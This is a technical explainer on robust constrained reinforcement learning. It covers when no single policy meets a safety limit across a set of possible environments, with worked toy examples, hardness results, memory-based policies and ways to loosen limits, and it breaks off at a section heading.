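# What to do when no single reinforcement-learning policy is safe in every environment it may face

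## The problem: one safety limit, many possible environments

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. This goal does not discourage harm that the reward leaves out. Constrained reinforcement learning therefore counts some harm separately, such as collisions or overheated motors, and accepts only behaviour that keeps the expected count under a limit.

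A policy that meets a safety limit in training may break it in use if the real environment differs from the one it trained in. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) lists wear and tear, uncalibrated sensors and the gap between a simulator and a real machine among the causes. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) gives the example of a drone that crashes because such a difference leaves it with an empty battery. A designer can require the policy to meet the limit in every environment that seems possible, but sometimes no policy can do so, and the designer then has to give something up.

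### From one environment to a set of them

The standard model of acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward or cost for each step, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. An environment is one fully specified MDP.

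A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) sorts policies by the information they use. A history-dependent policy may use everything observed so far, while a memoryless (or "stationary") policy uses only the current state. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), there is always an optimal policy that is memoryless and does not randomise. This is no longer true in general when the environment is uncertain.

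A constrained MDP attaches several costs to each step. One is the objective, which the agent should minimise (maximising reward is the same problem with the sign reversed). The others are safety costs, each with a limit. *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) gives a commercial example in which an owner minimises working cost while keeping opportunity cost below a bound. The notation $J_{c,P}(\pi)$ means the expected total of cost $c$ when policy $\pi$ runs in the environment with transitions $P$. With objective cost $c_0$, safety costs $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and limits $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the problem is to minimise $J_{c_0,P}(\pi)$ subject to $J_{c_n,P}(\pi) \le b_n$ for every $n$. Over an infinite horizon, the total usually discounts a cost $t$ steps ahead by a factor $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so it effectively covers about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps.

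The limit applies to an average over runs, so a policy with an expected count of 3 violations may produce many runs with none and a few with ten. Control engineers often want a stricter limit. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) study limits on the state that must hold at every step, forever, such as never touching an obstacle, in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ contains the environments that the designer considers possible, and is assumed to include the true one. It may be a short list or a continuum. Grand-Clément describes a typical construction in which the designer estimates the transition probabilities from recorded data and includes every environment whose probabilities lie within some margin of the estimates. The margin is wider for transitions that are rare in the data.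 If a set built this way contains the true environment with probability 95%, then a guarantee that covers every environment in the set holds for the true one with probability at least 95%.

The robust constrained MDP puts the pieces together. In the form that Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, use, it is

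$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_{c_0,P}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J_{c_n,P}(\pi) \le b_n \quad \text{for } n = 1, \dots, N.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the smallest worst-case objective cost among those whose worst-case safety costs stay under their limits. The motivating example is a self-driving car that should be efficient and keep its distance from obstacles, whatever the road, weather or condition of its parts.

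The formula takes each maximum separately, so the worst environment for the objective may differ from the worst one for safety. For example, the road surface that slows a car down most may not be the one that makes it crash. Wang and colleagues point out that, as a result, one can no longer use the convenient method for ordinary constrained MDPs of adding the objective and a weighted safety cost into a single cost and solving a plain MDP. Mankowitz and colleagues also consider a milder version that takes the worst case only for the safety cost and judges reward in a single environment. The choice between the two versions doesn't affect whether any policy meets the safety limit, because that depends only on the safety cost.

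A policy that respects every limit in every environment of $\mathcal{U}$ is robustly safe. The worst-case violation of a policy is the largest amount by which it exceeds a limit anywhere in the set:

$$\max_{n}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \big( J_{c_n,P}(\pi) - b_n \big).$$

If this number is positive for every policy, the problem is infeasible.

Much of the theory excludes that case by assumption. Kitamura and colleagues assume that a robustly safe policy exists. Wang and colleagues, like Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, make the slightly stronger assumption that some policy meets the limits with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues penalizes breaking the limit and raises the penalty weight for as long as the current policy breaks it. They prove that the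 right weight is at most $2/(\zeta(1-\gamma))$, where $\zeta$ is the room to spare. The bound goes to infinity as $\zeta$ approaches zero, and if no safe policy exists, no weight is high enough to produce one. Checking the assumption beforehand can also be hard. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that even approximating the best achievable worst case can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

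### Ten rounds, two actions

The problem can be infeasible even in a toy example, closely modelled on one in Grand-Clément's notes. An agent plays ten rounds, each starting from the same state, where it goes left or right. In environment E1, going right always causes one violation and going left never causes any. In E2, the reverse is true. The true environment is one of these two and stays the same throughout. There is no discounting, and the limit allows 3 expected violations over the ten rounds.

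The agent needs one policy for both E1 and E2. Either environment alone is trivial, because always going left gives 0 violations in E1 and always going right gives 0 in E2.

Every decision happens in the same state, so a single number describes a memoryless policy: the probability $p$ of going left. In E1 each move right causes a violation, so the expected number of violations is $10(1-p)$. In E2 the expected number is $10p$. Staying within the limit requires $p \ge 0.7$ in E1 and $p \le 0.3$ in E2, so no value of $p$ satisfies the limit in both.

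For a memoryless policy, the two expected violation counts add up to 10 whatever $p$ is, so the larger is at least 5, and it equals 5 exactly when $p = 1/2$. The best worst case is therefore 5 expected violations, 2 over the limit, although 0 is achievable in each environment on its own. Letting $p$ vary with the round number doesn't help, because the two chances of a violation still add up to 1 in each round. A history-dependent policy can do better, because the outcome of the first round reveals which environment is the true one and the policy can act on it.

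### When the set contains more than the designer meant

The set {E1, E2} encodes the knowledge that exactly one of the two actions is harmful. Much of the theory uses rectangular uncertainty sets, which cannot encode such a link between actions because the uncertain transitions of each state and action vary independently of all the others. For each state $s$ and action $a$, there is a set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ of possible next-state distributions. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ is the Cartesian product of these sets, so every way of picking one element from each $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ gives an environment in $\mathcal{U}$. The name comes from the geometric rectangle, a set of points whose two coordinates vary independently within their own bounds.

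Rectangular sets make a policy's worst case easier to compute. For an arbitrary set, *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with $s$-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that finding the worst case of even one given policy is NP-hard. For a rectangular set, one can find it state by state, with the same recursive methods that solve ordinary MDPs. Rectangular sets can also arise without anyone choosing them deliberately. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, draw a separate neighbourhood around the estimated transitions of each state and action, which always produces a rectangular set.

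A looser condition, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but lets the actions within a state be linked. The set {E1, E2} satisfies it because only one state has uncertain transitions. Many real uncertainties satisfy neither condition. If a single unknown quantity, such as road friction, affects braking in every state, the transitions in one state determine those in the others.

Suppose a designer treats the example's two actions as independent. Going left is safe in one environment and harmful in the other, so the designer allows for both possibilities, and does the same for going right. The smallest rectangular set that contains E1 and E2 therefore includes all four combinations.

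| Environment | Going left | Going right | Expected violations in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | safe | violation | $10(1-p)$ |
| E2 | violation | safe | $10p$ |
| E3 | safe | safe | 0 |
| E4 | violation | violation | 10 |

E3 is harmless, but every policy, with or without memory, incurs 10 violations in E4, so the lowest achievable worst case rises from 5 violations to 10. Nobody had evidence that both actions might fail together. E4 is in the set only because the description dropped the link between the actions. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues mention the usual complaint that rectangular sets can make policies overly conservative. With a hard limit, the effect can be worse, because the enlarged problem may have no solution even when the original had one.

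Making the set convex can have the same effect as making it rectangular. Many results also require convexity, meaning that the set contains every blend of its members. In a blend of E1 and E2, left causes a violation with probability $q$ in each round, and right with probability $1-q$. Adding the blends changes nothing for memoryless policies, because their worst case is still E1 or E2 and the best achievable figure remains 5. But at $q = 1/2$ both actions are equally bad in every round, so there is nothing to learn, and even a policy with perfect memory has 5 expected violations. If the designer is sure that the true environment is either E1 or E2, adding the blends for mathematical convenience discards a fact that a policy with memory could have used.

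### Fixed but unknown, or changing at every step

So far, this section has treated the true environment as unknown but fixed, as when the length of a robot's leg is uncertain. The environment may also change from one step to the next while staying inside the set of possible environments, as when the wind gusts. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the exact meaning of "worst case" depends on such choices.

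Researchers usually analyse them by imagining an opponent who picks the environment to do the most damage. When the environment is fixed, the opponent picks once, before the first step. When it may change, Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases: before each pick, the opponent sees the current state and the agent's action, only the current state, or neither. In the ten-round example, the last two cases are equivalent because every decision happens in the same state.

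If an opponent picks E1 or E2 anew in each round before the agent acts, the agent's best plan is to go left with probability 1/2 every time, which gives 5 expected violations. A memoryless policy in a fixed environment gives the same number, but here memory wouldn't help, because what happens in one round has no bearing on the next. If the opponent instead picks after seeing the action, it chooses E2 when the agent goes left and E1 when the agent goes right, for a total of 10 violations.

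The rectangular enlargement gives the same figure. Grand-Clément proves that, for a memoryless policy, an opponent who picks after seeing each state and action does exactly as much damage as the worst fixed environment in the smallest rectangular set containing the original one. Mankowitz and colleagues similarly describe rectangularity as letting nature choose any model from the set at each step. A rectangular set therefore protects against changing environments without any further penalty. But if the environment is in fact fixed, the designer doesn't need that protection, and in the example it adds 5 violations to the worst case.

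### Two causes of infeasibility

Each environment in the set has a collection of policies that are safe in it. A robustly safe policy must belong to all of these collections, and such a policy can fail to exist in two ways.

Environments are in conflict when each has a safe policy but no single policy is safe in all of them. E1 and E2 are in conflict for memoryless policies, since one requires $p \ge 0.7$ and the other requires $p \le 0.3$.

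Or one of the collections may be empty, as it is for E4. Then no policy is safe across the whole set, whatever the other environments are. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with an emergency-braking task. Their controller looks only five steps ahead and reacts too late. By the fourth step it is braking as hard as the vehicle allows, but a violation is already unavoidable. If the uncertainty set includes an environment with weak enough brakes, a violation there is unavoidable from the start. A collection is also empty if its environment has several limits that can be met separately but not together.

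A failed search does not establish either cause. In the same braking task, a policy trained for 50 steps drove into states where it could no longer satisfy its constraint, while one trained for 10,000 steps avoided them. Yang and colleagues therefore name imperfect policy solving, along with a badly designed constraint, as one of the two reasons infeasibility arises in practice. When imperfect solving is the reason, more training may be enough.

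The way the set is drawn can also turn one cause into the other. {E1, E2} is a conflict, but its rectangular enlargement contains an environment with no safe policy. So when a single environment has no safe policy, the first question is whether it is in the set because of evidence or only because of the Cartesian product. If it is there only because of the product, the easiest remedy is to redraw the set.

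If the set of environments is correct, the fallbacks worth trying depend on why no single policy is safe in all of them. Loosening the limit works both when environments conflict and when one is hopeless, though in the example with E4 the limit would have to rise to 10 violations in ten rounds, which forbids nothing. Covering fewer environments also works in both cases. The designer has some choice about which conflicting environment to drop, but must drop a hopeless one, and the guarantee then doesn't cover it.

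Preparing several policies and switching between them during operation addresses only conflicts. It can pair E1 with going left and E2 with going right, but it has no safe policy to pair with E4. Handing over to a backup policy limited to the original actions also fails in E4, because the main policy and the backup together form a single history-dependent policy, and every such policy fails there. A backup can help in E4 only if it adds an action that the model left out, such as stopping the machine before the round begins.

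## Finding out whether a robustly safe policy exists

Before giving anything up, a designer should know whether a robustly safe policy really is out of reach. In principle, one minimisation settles this. Take the worst-case violation of a policy and make it as small as possible over some class of policies $\Pi$:

$$v(\Pi) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi}\ \max_{n}\ \max_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \big( J_{c_n,P}(\pi) - b_n \big).$$

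If $v(\Pi)$ is zero or negative, the policy that attains the minimum is robustly safe. If it is positive, the class contains no robustly safe policy. In the ten-round example, the memoryless policy with the best worst case has 5 expected violations in its worst environment. The limit is 3, so $v = 2$ for memoryless policies.

Confirming that a robustly safe policy exists is much easier than confirming that none does. One such policy is enough to prove existence. For a finite list of environments, anyone can compute its expected costs in each by solving a system of linear equations, then compare them with the limits. Proving that no such policy exists means ruling out every policy in the class, which takes a lower bound on $v$. The lowest worst-case violation that a search has found is only an upper bound. In the ten-round example, a lower bound for memoryless policies is easy to find because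 their two violation counts always add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5.

It makes sense to check first whether each environment has a safe policy on its own. Each check is an ordinary constrained MDP, for which Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues list linear programming as a method with guarantees. If any environment has no safe policy, the search can stop, because no policy can be safe in all of them. When there are too many environments to solve one by one, a trained classifier can estimate which of them have a safe policy. If they all do, it is still much harder to determine whether a single policy is safe in every environment.

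### How training gets stuck

The usual way to look for the minimum is descent, which starts with some policy, finds the environment where that policy does worst, changes the policy slightly to lower the cost there, and repeats. With one environment, descent reaches the best memoryless policy, provided that every state has some chance of being the starting state. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues show that descent can fail to reach the best memoryless policy with just two environments.

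Their counterexample has three states, $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_+$, and two actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Leaving $s_+$ costs 1 and everything else is free. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with probability 0.45 each, and in $s_+$ with probability 0.1. In the first environment, the transitions are as follows:

- Action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$, from either $s_1$ or $s_2$.
- Action $a_2$ leads from $s_1$ to $s_+$, but keeps an agent that is already in $s_2$ where it is.
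- From $s_+$, the agent always moves on to $s_2$.

The second environment is the mirror image, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ exchanged.

A policy that always takes $a_1$ never moves into $s_+$, so it incurs a cost only if it starts there. Its expected cost is 0.1 in both environments. A policy that always takes $a_2$ also incurs a cost after one step if it starts in $s_1$ in the first environment or in $s_2$ in the second, so its expected cost is $0.1 + 0.45 \times 0.9 = 0.505$ in both.

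Suppose training starts from "always $a_2$" and tries $a_1$ in $s_1$ with a small probability $x$. In the first environment, the agent then stays longer in $s_1$ before going to $s_+$. Discounting gives later costs less weight, so the expected cost falls by about $0.04x$. In the second environment, $a_2$ keeps the agent away from $s_+$ when it is in $s_1$, but $a_1$ moves it to $s_2$, from which $a_2$ leads to $s_+$. The agent spends most of its time in $s_1$ there, so the expected cost rises by about $7.3x$, and the worst case gets worse. Trying $a_1$ in $s_2$ has the same effect with the environments exchanged, and trying it in both states raises the cost in both environments.

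"Always $a_2$" is thus a strict local minimum of the worst-case cost, so every small change to the policy raises that cost. A much better policy exists, but the cost rises before it falls on the way there. At the halfway point, where each action has probability 1/2 in both states, the cost is about 1.94.

Descent still moves slightly around this point. If it first follows the gradient of the first environment, it slightly raises the probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$. That makes the second environment the worse one, so the next step undoes the increase and may make a similar one in $s_2$, and so on. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently small learning rate $\eta$, no action probability moves more than $3\eta$ from where it started.

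If this were a safety cost with a limit of 0.3, such a run would stay about 0.2 over the limit indefinitely, and the designer might well conclude that the problem was infeasible. More training would not eliminate the violation, although it did in the emergency-braking task of Yang and colleagues. Restarting near "always $a_1$" would find a safe policy immediately.

*Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) gives another example of this trap, in a short problem that also has two environments. The trapped policy has a worst-case cost of 0, while the best policy has a worst-case cost of −1.

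Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues also identify two conditions under which descent finds the minimum. The first is that every policy has only one worst set of transition probabilities. Li proves that, for a finite list of environments with a single cost, this holds only if the same environment is worst for every policy, in which case the designer could have deleted the others. The second is that, whenever several environments tie as worst for a policy, one of them gives the highest expected cost after every state and action. This holds for rectangular sets with a single cost. Whether descent is reliable for s-rectangular sets is an open question.

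Even where the guarantee holds, it is too weak to help the designer decide when to give up on a run. The bound on the number of updates contains the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-18}$, which is $10^{18}$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

### The withdrawn guarantee of EpiRC-PGS

The same difficulty has undone a published guarantee. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues had presented their method, EpiRC-PGS, as the first algorithm certain to find a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP. It uses what optimisation researchers call the epigraph form. Write $f(\pi)$ for the worst-case objective cost of a policy and $h(\pi)$ for its worst-case violation. The algorithm looks for the smallest budget $y$ such that

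$$\min_{\pi}\ \max\{\, f(\pi) - y,\ h(\pi) \,\} \le 0,$$

meaning that some policy keeps its objective cost within $y$ and its safety costs within their limits. An outer loop narrows down $y$ by repeatedly halving an interval. For each $y$, an inner loop minimises the maximum by descent, working at every step on whichever of the two terms is larger. This avoids a weakness of Lagrangian methods, which add the terms together, so that their gradients can cancel. With $y$ so large that the objective never matters, the inner loop performs the feasibility test.

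The outer loop halves the interval correctly only if the inner loop gives the right answer each time. To ensure this, the original paper included a theorem that descent on the inner problem could stop only at a global minimum. In an erratum, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues now report that the proof is wrong. They withdraw the main result that relied on it, a guarantee of finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal after a number of policy evaluations that grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

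The mistake concerns ties, where several environments are equally bad for a policy. Each environment has its own gradient, and descent can stall if some weighted average of these gradients offers no improvement. The proof assumed that an average always offers at least as much improvement as the least promising single gradient. The erratum refutes this with the gradients −1 and +1 for a quantity that can move either way. Each gradient alone allows improvement, but their average is zero. The assumption fails in the same way in the three-state example, where each environment's gradient alone favors trying a little $a_1$, but the average of the two gradients disfavors it.

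Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik (2023) made a similar claim for problems without safety limits. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues found a different error in that proof, where one step bounds a quantity that cannot be negative by one that cannot be positive. Kitamura also led the work on EpiRC-PGS.

A policy that EpiRC-PGS finds is still robustly safe if it meets the limits when evaluated in every environment. But when the algorithm finds no safe policy, we can no longer conclude that none exists. The original paper never drew that conclusion about the problem as a whole, since it assumed from the start that a safe policy exists, but it relied on the same inference for every value of $y$.

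### Why there is no fast general test

A better search algorithm cannot fully fix this. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that deciding whether a robust constrained MDP has a robustly safe memoryless policy is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is rectangular. No known algorithm is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a safety problem. The puzzle is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true".

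In the simpler version of the construction, there is one environment per clause. The agent first moves to a state for that clause, picks one of the clause's three variables, and goes to that variable's state. There it chooses "true" or "false". If the choice makes the clause true, nothing further happens; otherwise, the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step forever.

The environments share the variable states, and a memoryless policy has to behave the same way in such a state whichever clause led to it. A memoryless policy that does not randomise therefore assigns one value to each variable, and it has zero cost in every environment exactly when those values satisfy every clause. If no assignment satisfies every clause, every memoryless policy, randomised or not, has a worst-case cost of at least $0.5\gamma^3/(1-\gamma)$, about 3.6 at $\gamma = 0.9$. Because of this gap, even an approximate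 answer would solve the puzzle.

That set of environments is not rectangular, since the transitions in different states depend on the same clause. The second version therefore moves the clauses into the safety costs. Only the first transition is uncertain, and it may lead to any clause state. Each clause has its own safety cost, which is highest when the agent lands on that clause. At $\gamma = 0.9$ each limit is about 8.18. Some memoryless policy meets all the limits if the puzzle has a solution; otherwise, every memoryless policy exceeds at least one limit by 0.37 or more.

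This construction needs as many limits as there are clauses, so it does not show how hard the test is with two or three limits. With one limit and a rectangular set, the test is easy because minimising the single worst-case cost is a robust MDP of the kind that dynamic programming solves to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. A designer who can accept both simplifications can get a reliable answer, but it applies to the rectangular set, which may contain environments the designer did not mean to include.

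Without rectangularity, two environments and one cost are enough to make the problem hard. Li shows this with another puzzle, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. At each stage the agent goes left or right. Going left costs the stage's number in one environment, and going right costs it in the other. A policy that never randomises therefore sorts the numbers into two groups, and its worst-case cost is the larger sum. It can meet a limit of half the total only if an equal split exists. A policy that tosses a coin at every stage would meet that limit even without an equal split, so Li adds a second decision to each stage that penalises such randomising, and the problem stays NP-hard. Li's result concerns the exact optimum, while that of Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues also rules out fast approximation.

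All of these results are about the hardest instances. A small problem, or one with a convenient structure, may still be quick to settle.

### The answer depends on the class of policies

The hardness proofs above are for memoryless policies, and memory would make the 3-SAT constructions trivial. A policy that remembered which clause state it had come through could choose a satisfying value every time, so it would meet the limits for every puzzle, solvable or not. If $v$ is positive for memoryless policies, the next step is therefore to try a larger class of policies.

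A modest extension is to draw a memoryless policy at random at the start of each episode and use it throughout. In the ten-round example, the agent could toss a coin before the first round to choose between "always left" and "always right". In either environment, it would then have either 0 violations or the maximum of 10, with equal probability. The expected number is still 5, so this is no improvement.

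In other problems the single draw does help. One example is a stage of Li's second construction, with the number 1. The agent starts at A. In the first environment, going left leads to B and costs 1, while going right ends the episode. At B, going left costs another 1 and going right ends the episode. In the second environment, left and right swap roles at both A and B. If a memoryless policy goes left with probability $a$ at A and $b$ at B, its expected costs in the two environments are $a(1+b)$ and $(1-a)(2-b)$. The larger of these is always at least 2/3, and it equals 2/3 when $a = 2/3$ and $b = 0$.

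A single fair coin toss can instead choose between two policies, "left at A, right at B" and "right at A, left at B". Each policy costs 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the expected cost is 1/2 in both. With a limit of 0.6, the problem is feasible for a policy drawn once in this way, but infeasible for memoryless policies, because they have to randomise the two decisions separately.

Bordais and Raskin (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* that for any random draw among history-dependent policies, some single history-dependent policy gives every event the same probability as the draw does in each environment. Once policies can depend on history, there is therefore no need to consider an initial random draw as well.

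In the ten-round example, a robustly safe policy exists only if the agent can use memory. The agent goes left or right with probability 1/2 each in round one, then repeats the move for the remaining nine rounds if there was no violation and switches if there was. One outcome is enough to distinguish E1 from E2, so any violation happens in round one, and the expected number of violations is 0.5 in either environment. The limit is 3, so memory lowers $v$ from 2 to −2.5. A deterministic policy that goes left first and then reacts the same way is also within the limit, with no violations in E1 and one in E2.

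No policy can do better than 0.5. In round one the agent doesn't yet know which environment it is in, and its chances of a violation in E1 and in E2 add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Each possible first move is harmful in one of the two environments, so no policy of any class can guarantee zero violations. If the limit were zero, the problem would be infeasible with or without memory.

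The gain also depends on the environment staying the same from round to round. If an opponent can choose between E1 and E2 before each round, the best worst case returns to 5, with or without memory. A designer who relies on memory to make a problem feasible is therefore assuming a fixed environment, which the memoryless test does not require.

Memory also has a practical drawback. The description of a history-dependent policy can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so Li analyzes only policies without memory.

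### Theory for a finite list of environments

A body of theory covers policies with memory that face a finite list of fixed environments. *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (Raskin and Sankur, 2014) introduced the model, in which the environments share their states and actions, and the agent sees the current state but not which environment it is in. One of its examples is a treatment guideline that has to work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart in advance.

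The requirements in this literature concern the probability of an event, such as never entering an unsafe state, whereas a constrained MDP limits an expected count. The strictest requirement, called almost-sure success, is that one policy succeeds with probability 1 in every environment. Limit-sure success is slightly weaker. It requires that, for any probability below 1, there is a single policy that succeeds with at least that probability in every environment. A designer may also settle for a fixed threshold, such as a 95% probability of success.

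*The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between the first two versions with a deck of cards. Someone has removed one card from a deck of 52. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like before naming the missing card. A player who waits until 51 different cards have turned up succeeds with probability 1. If someone has instead added a duplicate of one card, the player can't be certain which card it is after any finite number of looks. If they name the card they have seen most often, their probability of success approaches 1 as they keep looking, but never reaches it.

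The ten-round example fails both versions. If success means no violations at all, the highest probability of success that a policy can guarantee in both environments is 1/2. With the same policies, the problem is feasible when the limit is 3 expected violations, so the designer has to decide which kind of limit to use before running any test.

Raskin and Sankur worked out the case of two environments. *Robust Almost-Sure Reachability in Multi-Environment MDPs* (van der Vegt, Jansen and Junges, 2023) covered any number of environments when the goal is to reach a target state with probability 1. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (Suilen and colleagues, 2024) extended this to staying within a safe set of states and to a broad family of conditions on long-run behavior. Chatterjee and colleagues addressed limit-sure success and thresholds, and Bordais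 and Raskin then found a method for thresholds that uses fewer computational resources.

Several of the complexity results are stated in terms of memory. A problem is in PSPACE if it can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, even if the running time grows exponentially. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems in PSPACE and are at least as hard as 3-SAT.

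| Required in every environment | Number of environments | Cost of deciding | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with probability 1 | two | polynomial time | Raskin and Sankur |
| Reaching a target with probability 1 | any | PSPACE-complete | van der Vegt and colleagues |
| Staying safe with probability 1 | any | PSPACE-complete | Suilen and colleagues |
| Success as close to probability 1 as desired | two | polynomial time | Raskin and Sankur |
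| Success as close to probability 1 as desired | any | PSPACE-complete | Chatterjee and colleagues |
| Success with at least a given probability | two | NP-hard | Raskin and Sankur |
| The same, with a small margin of error | any | at most exponential memory | Bordais and Raskin |

For goals with probability 1 or close to it, the difficulty comes mainly from the number of environments, and the problems take polynomial time again if that number is fixed in advance. When the agent observes a transition that is impossible in some environment, it can rule that environment out permanently. To succeed with probability 1, all it needs to remember about its past is which environments remain, but $k$ environments have $2^k$ subsets. Van der Vegt and colleagues show that a successful policy may need memory exponential in $k$. Deciding whether such a policy exists takes much less memory, because their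 algorithm works through the subsets recursively and reuses the space. They also built a practical version, which outperformed tools for general problems with hidden information.

Deciding whether one policy can meet a given threshold in every environment is harder. Raskin and Sankur prove that this is NP-hard for two environments, even when the agent can never return to a state it has left, and whether or not the policy has memory. So although memory makes the 3-SAT constructions of Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues trivial, it does not make the general problem easy. The best policy may need unlimited memory to keep counting observations and judge which environment is more likely, but a policy with finite memory can come as close to the best as desired.

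### Proving infeasibility with a prior

Bordais and Raskin's method for thresholds also gives the lower bound that a failed search does not. They compare two ways of judging a policy. Under the universal semantics, a policy's value is its success probability in the worst environment, as in a robustly safe design. Under the prior semantics, the environment is drawn at random from known probabilities, called the prior, and a policy's value is its average success probability.

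A policy's probability of success in its worst environment cannot exceed its average across environments. So if even the best policy averages less than the required probability under some prior over the environments, no policy meets the requirement in all of them. Bordais and Raskin describe a small card game in which a deck has either two copies of card 1 and one of card 2, or the reverse. The player draws one card and then guesses which deck it came from. If both decks are equally likely, the best strategy is to guess the deck with two copies of the drawn card, which is right with probability 2/3. Therefore, no policy can guarantee a 90% chance of guessing correctly with both decks.

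Bordais and Raskin prove that such a certificate always exists. For each prior over the environments, take the average success probability of the best policy for that prior. The lowest of these averages equals the highest success probability that a policy can guarantee in every environment. To estimate the average for a given prior, their algorithm updates the probability of each environment as observations come in, and drops an environment once its probability is close to zero. With high probability, enough informative observations will bring at least one environment to that point. The algorithm repeats this calculation over a fine grid of priors. Moving a share $\delta$ of the probability from one environment to another changes the best average by at most $\delta$, so the lowest average on the grid is close to the true minimum. The procedure uses polynomial memory if the input probabilities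 are written in unary, where the number 1,000 takes a thousand marks. With two environments, a search similar to repeated halving replaces the grid.

The same reasoning works for expected costs over a fixed number of rounds. Suppose E1 has probability $q$ in the ten-round example. A policy with memory then has at least $\min(q, 1-q)$ expected violations, because its first move is a guess. The bound is highest at $q = 1/2$, where it is 0.5, which the coin-tossing policy achieves. Finding the best policy for a known prior can still be computationally hard. Suilen and colleagues note that this problem is PSPACE-complete for expected reward over a finite number of steps.

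For memoryless policies, a prior can still prove infeasibility, but some infeasible problems have no prior that proves it. In the two-decision example with A and B, the best bound from any prior is 1/2, while the best memoryless policy has a worst-case cost of 2/3. If the limit is 0.6, no memoryless policy is safe, but no prior can prove it. The bound from priors is exact only for classes that already include every policy that picks a member of the class at random and then follows it.

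## Loosening the safety limit

If no policy is robustly safe, a designer can keep every environment in the set and raise every safety limit by the same amount, called the slack. The smallest slack that makes the problem feasible is $v(\Pi)$, the smallest worst-case violation from the feasibility test. In the ten-round example, memoryless policies need a slack of 2, which raises the limit from 3 expected violations to 5, while a policy with memory needs no slack.

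The smallest slack leaves the agent little room to pursue anything but safety. With a limit of 5, the only memoryless policy that qualifies goes left with probability $p = 1/2$. If the agent also earns a reward of 1 each time it goes left, this policy earns 5 on average. With a slack $s$ of 2 or more, $p$ can rise to $(3+s)/10$ and the average reward to $3+s$, so each further unit of slack adds up to one unit of reward. The designer has to decide whether to allow more than the minimum slack.

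### Dividing the slack

Using the same slack for every limit makes sense only if all the limits are measured in the same unit. A robot with one limit on collisions and another on overheated motors needs a separate slack for each.

The slack can also differ between environments. At $p = 0.7$ the agent has 3 violations in E1 and 7 in E2, so the slacks are 0 and 4. At $p = 1/2$ they are 2 and 2. The sum is 4 for every $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, so minimising the total slack doesn't settle which of these policies to use. Minimising the larger slack gives $p = 1/2$, which is reasonable if the designer has no idea which environment is real. If E2 is unlikely, or violations do less damage there, $p = 0.7$ may be better.

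Ranking the constraints avoids weighing one slack against another. The designer makes the violation of the first constraint as small as possible, then minimises the violation of the second among the policies that achieve this, and so on, with reward last. If E1 ranks first, every $p \ge 0.7$ meets the limit there, and of these $p = 0.7$ does the least harm in E2. The opposite ranking gives $p = 0.3$. The drawback is that even a tiny increase in higher-ranked harm is ruled out, however much lower-ranked harm it would prevent. Each stage also needs a small tolerance, because algorithms find minima only approximately and few policies tie exactly.

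Designers can replace the limit with a penalty, so that the agent maximises its reward minus a weight $w$ times the excess over the limit. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that an unconstrained problem with penalties can approximate one with strict safety constraints arbitrarily closely, which lets designers use standard learning algorithms.

When no policy meets the limit, the weight determines how far the agent exceeds it. In the ten-round example with a reward for going left, a weight below 1 makes the reward for each move left larger than the penalty, so the agent always goes left and ends up 7 over the limit in E2. Any weight above 1 gives $p = 1/2$. No weight singles out a policy in between, so a designer who wants a compromise needs a weight that increases with the excess.

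### Resilient constrained reinforcement learning

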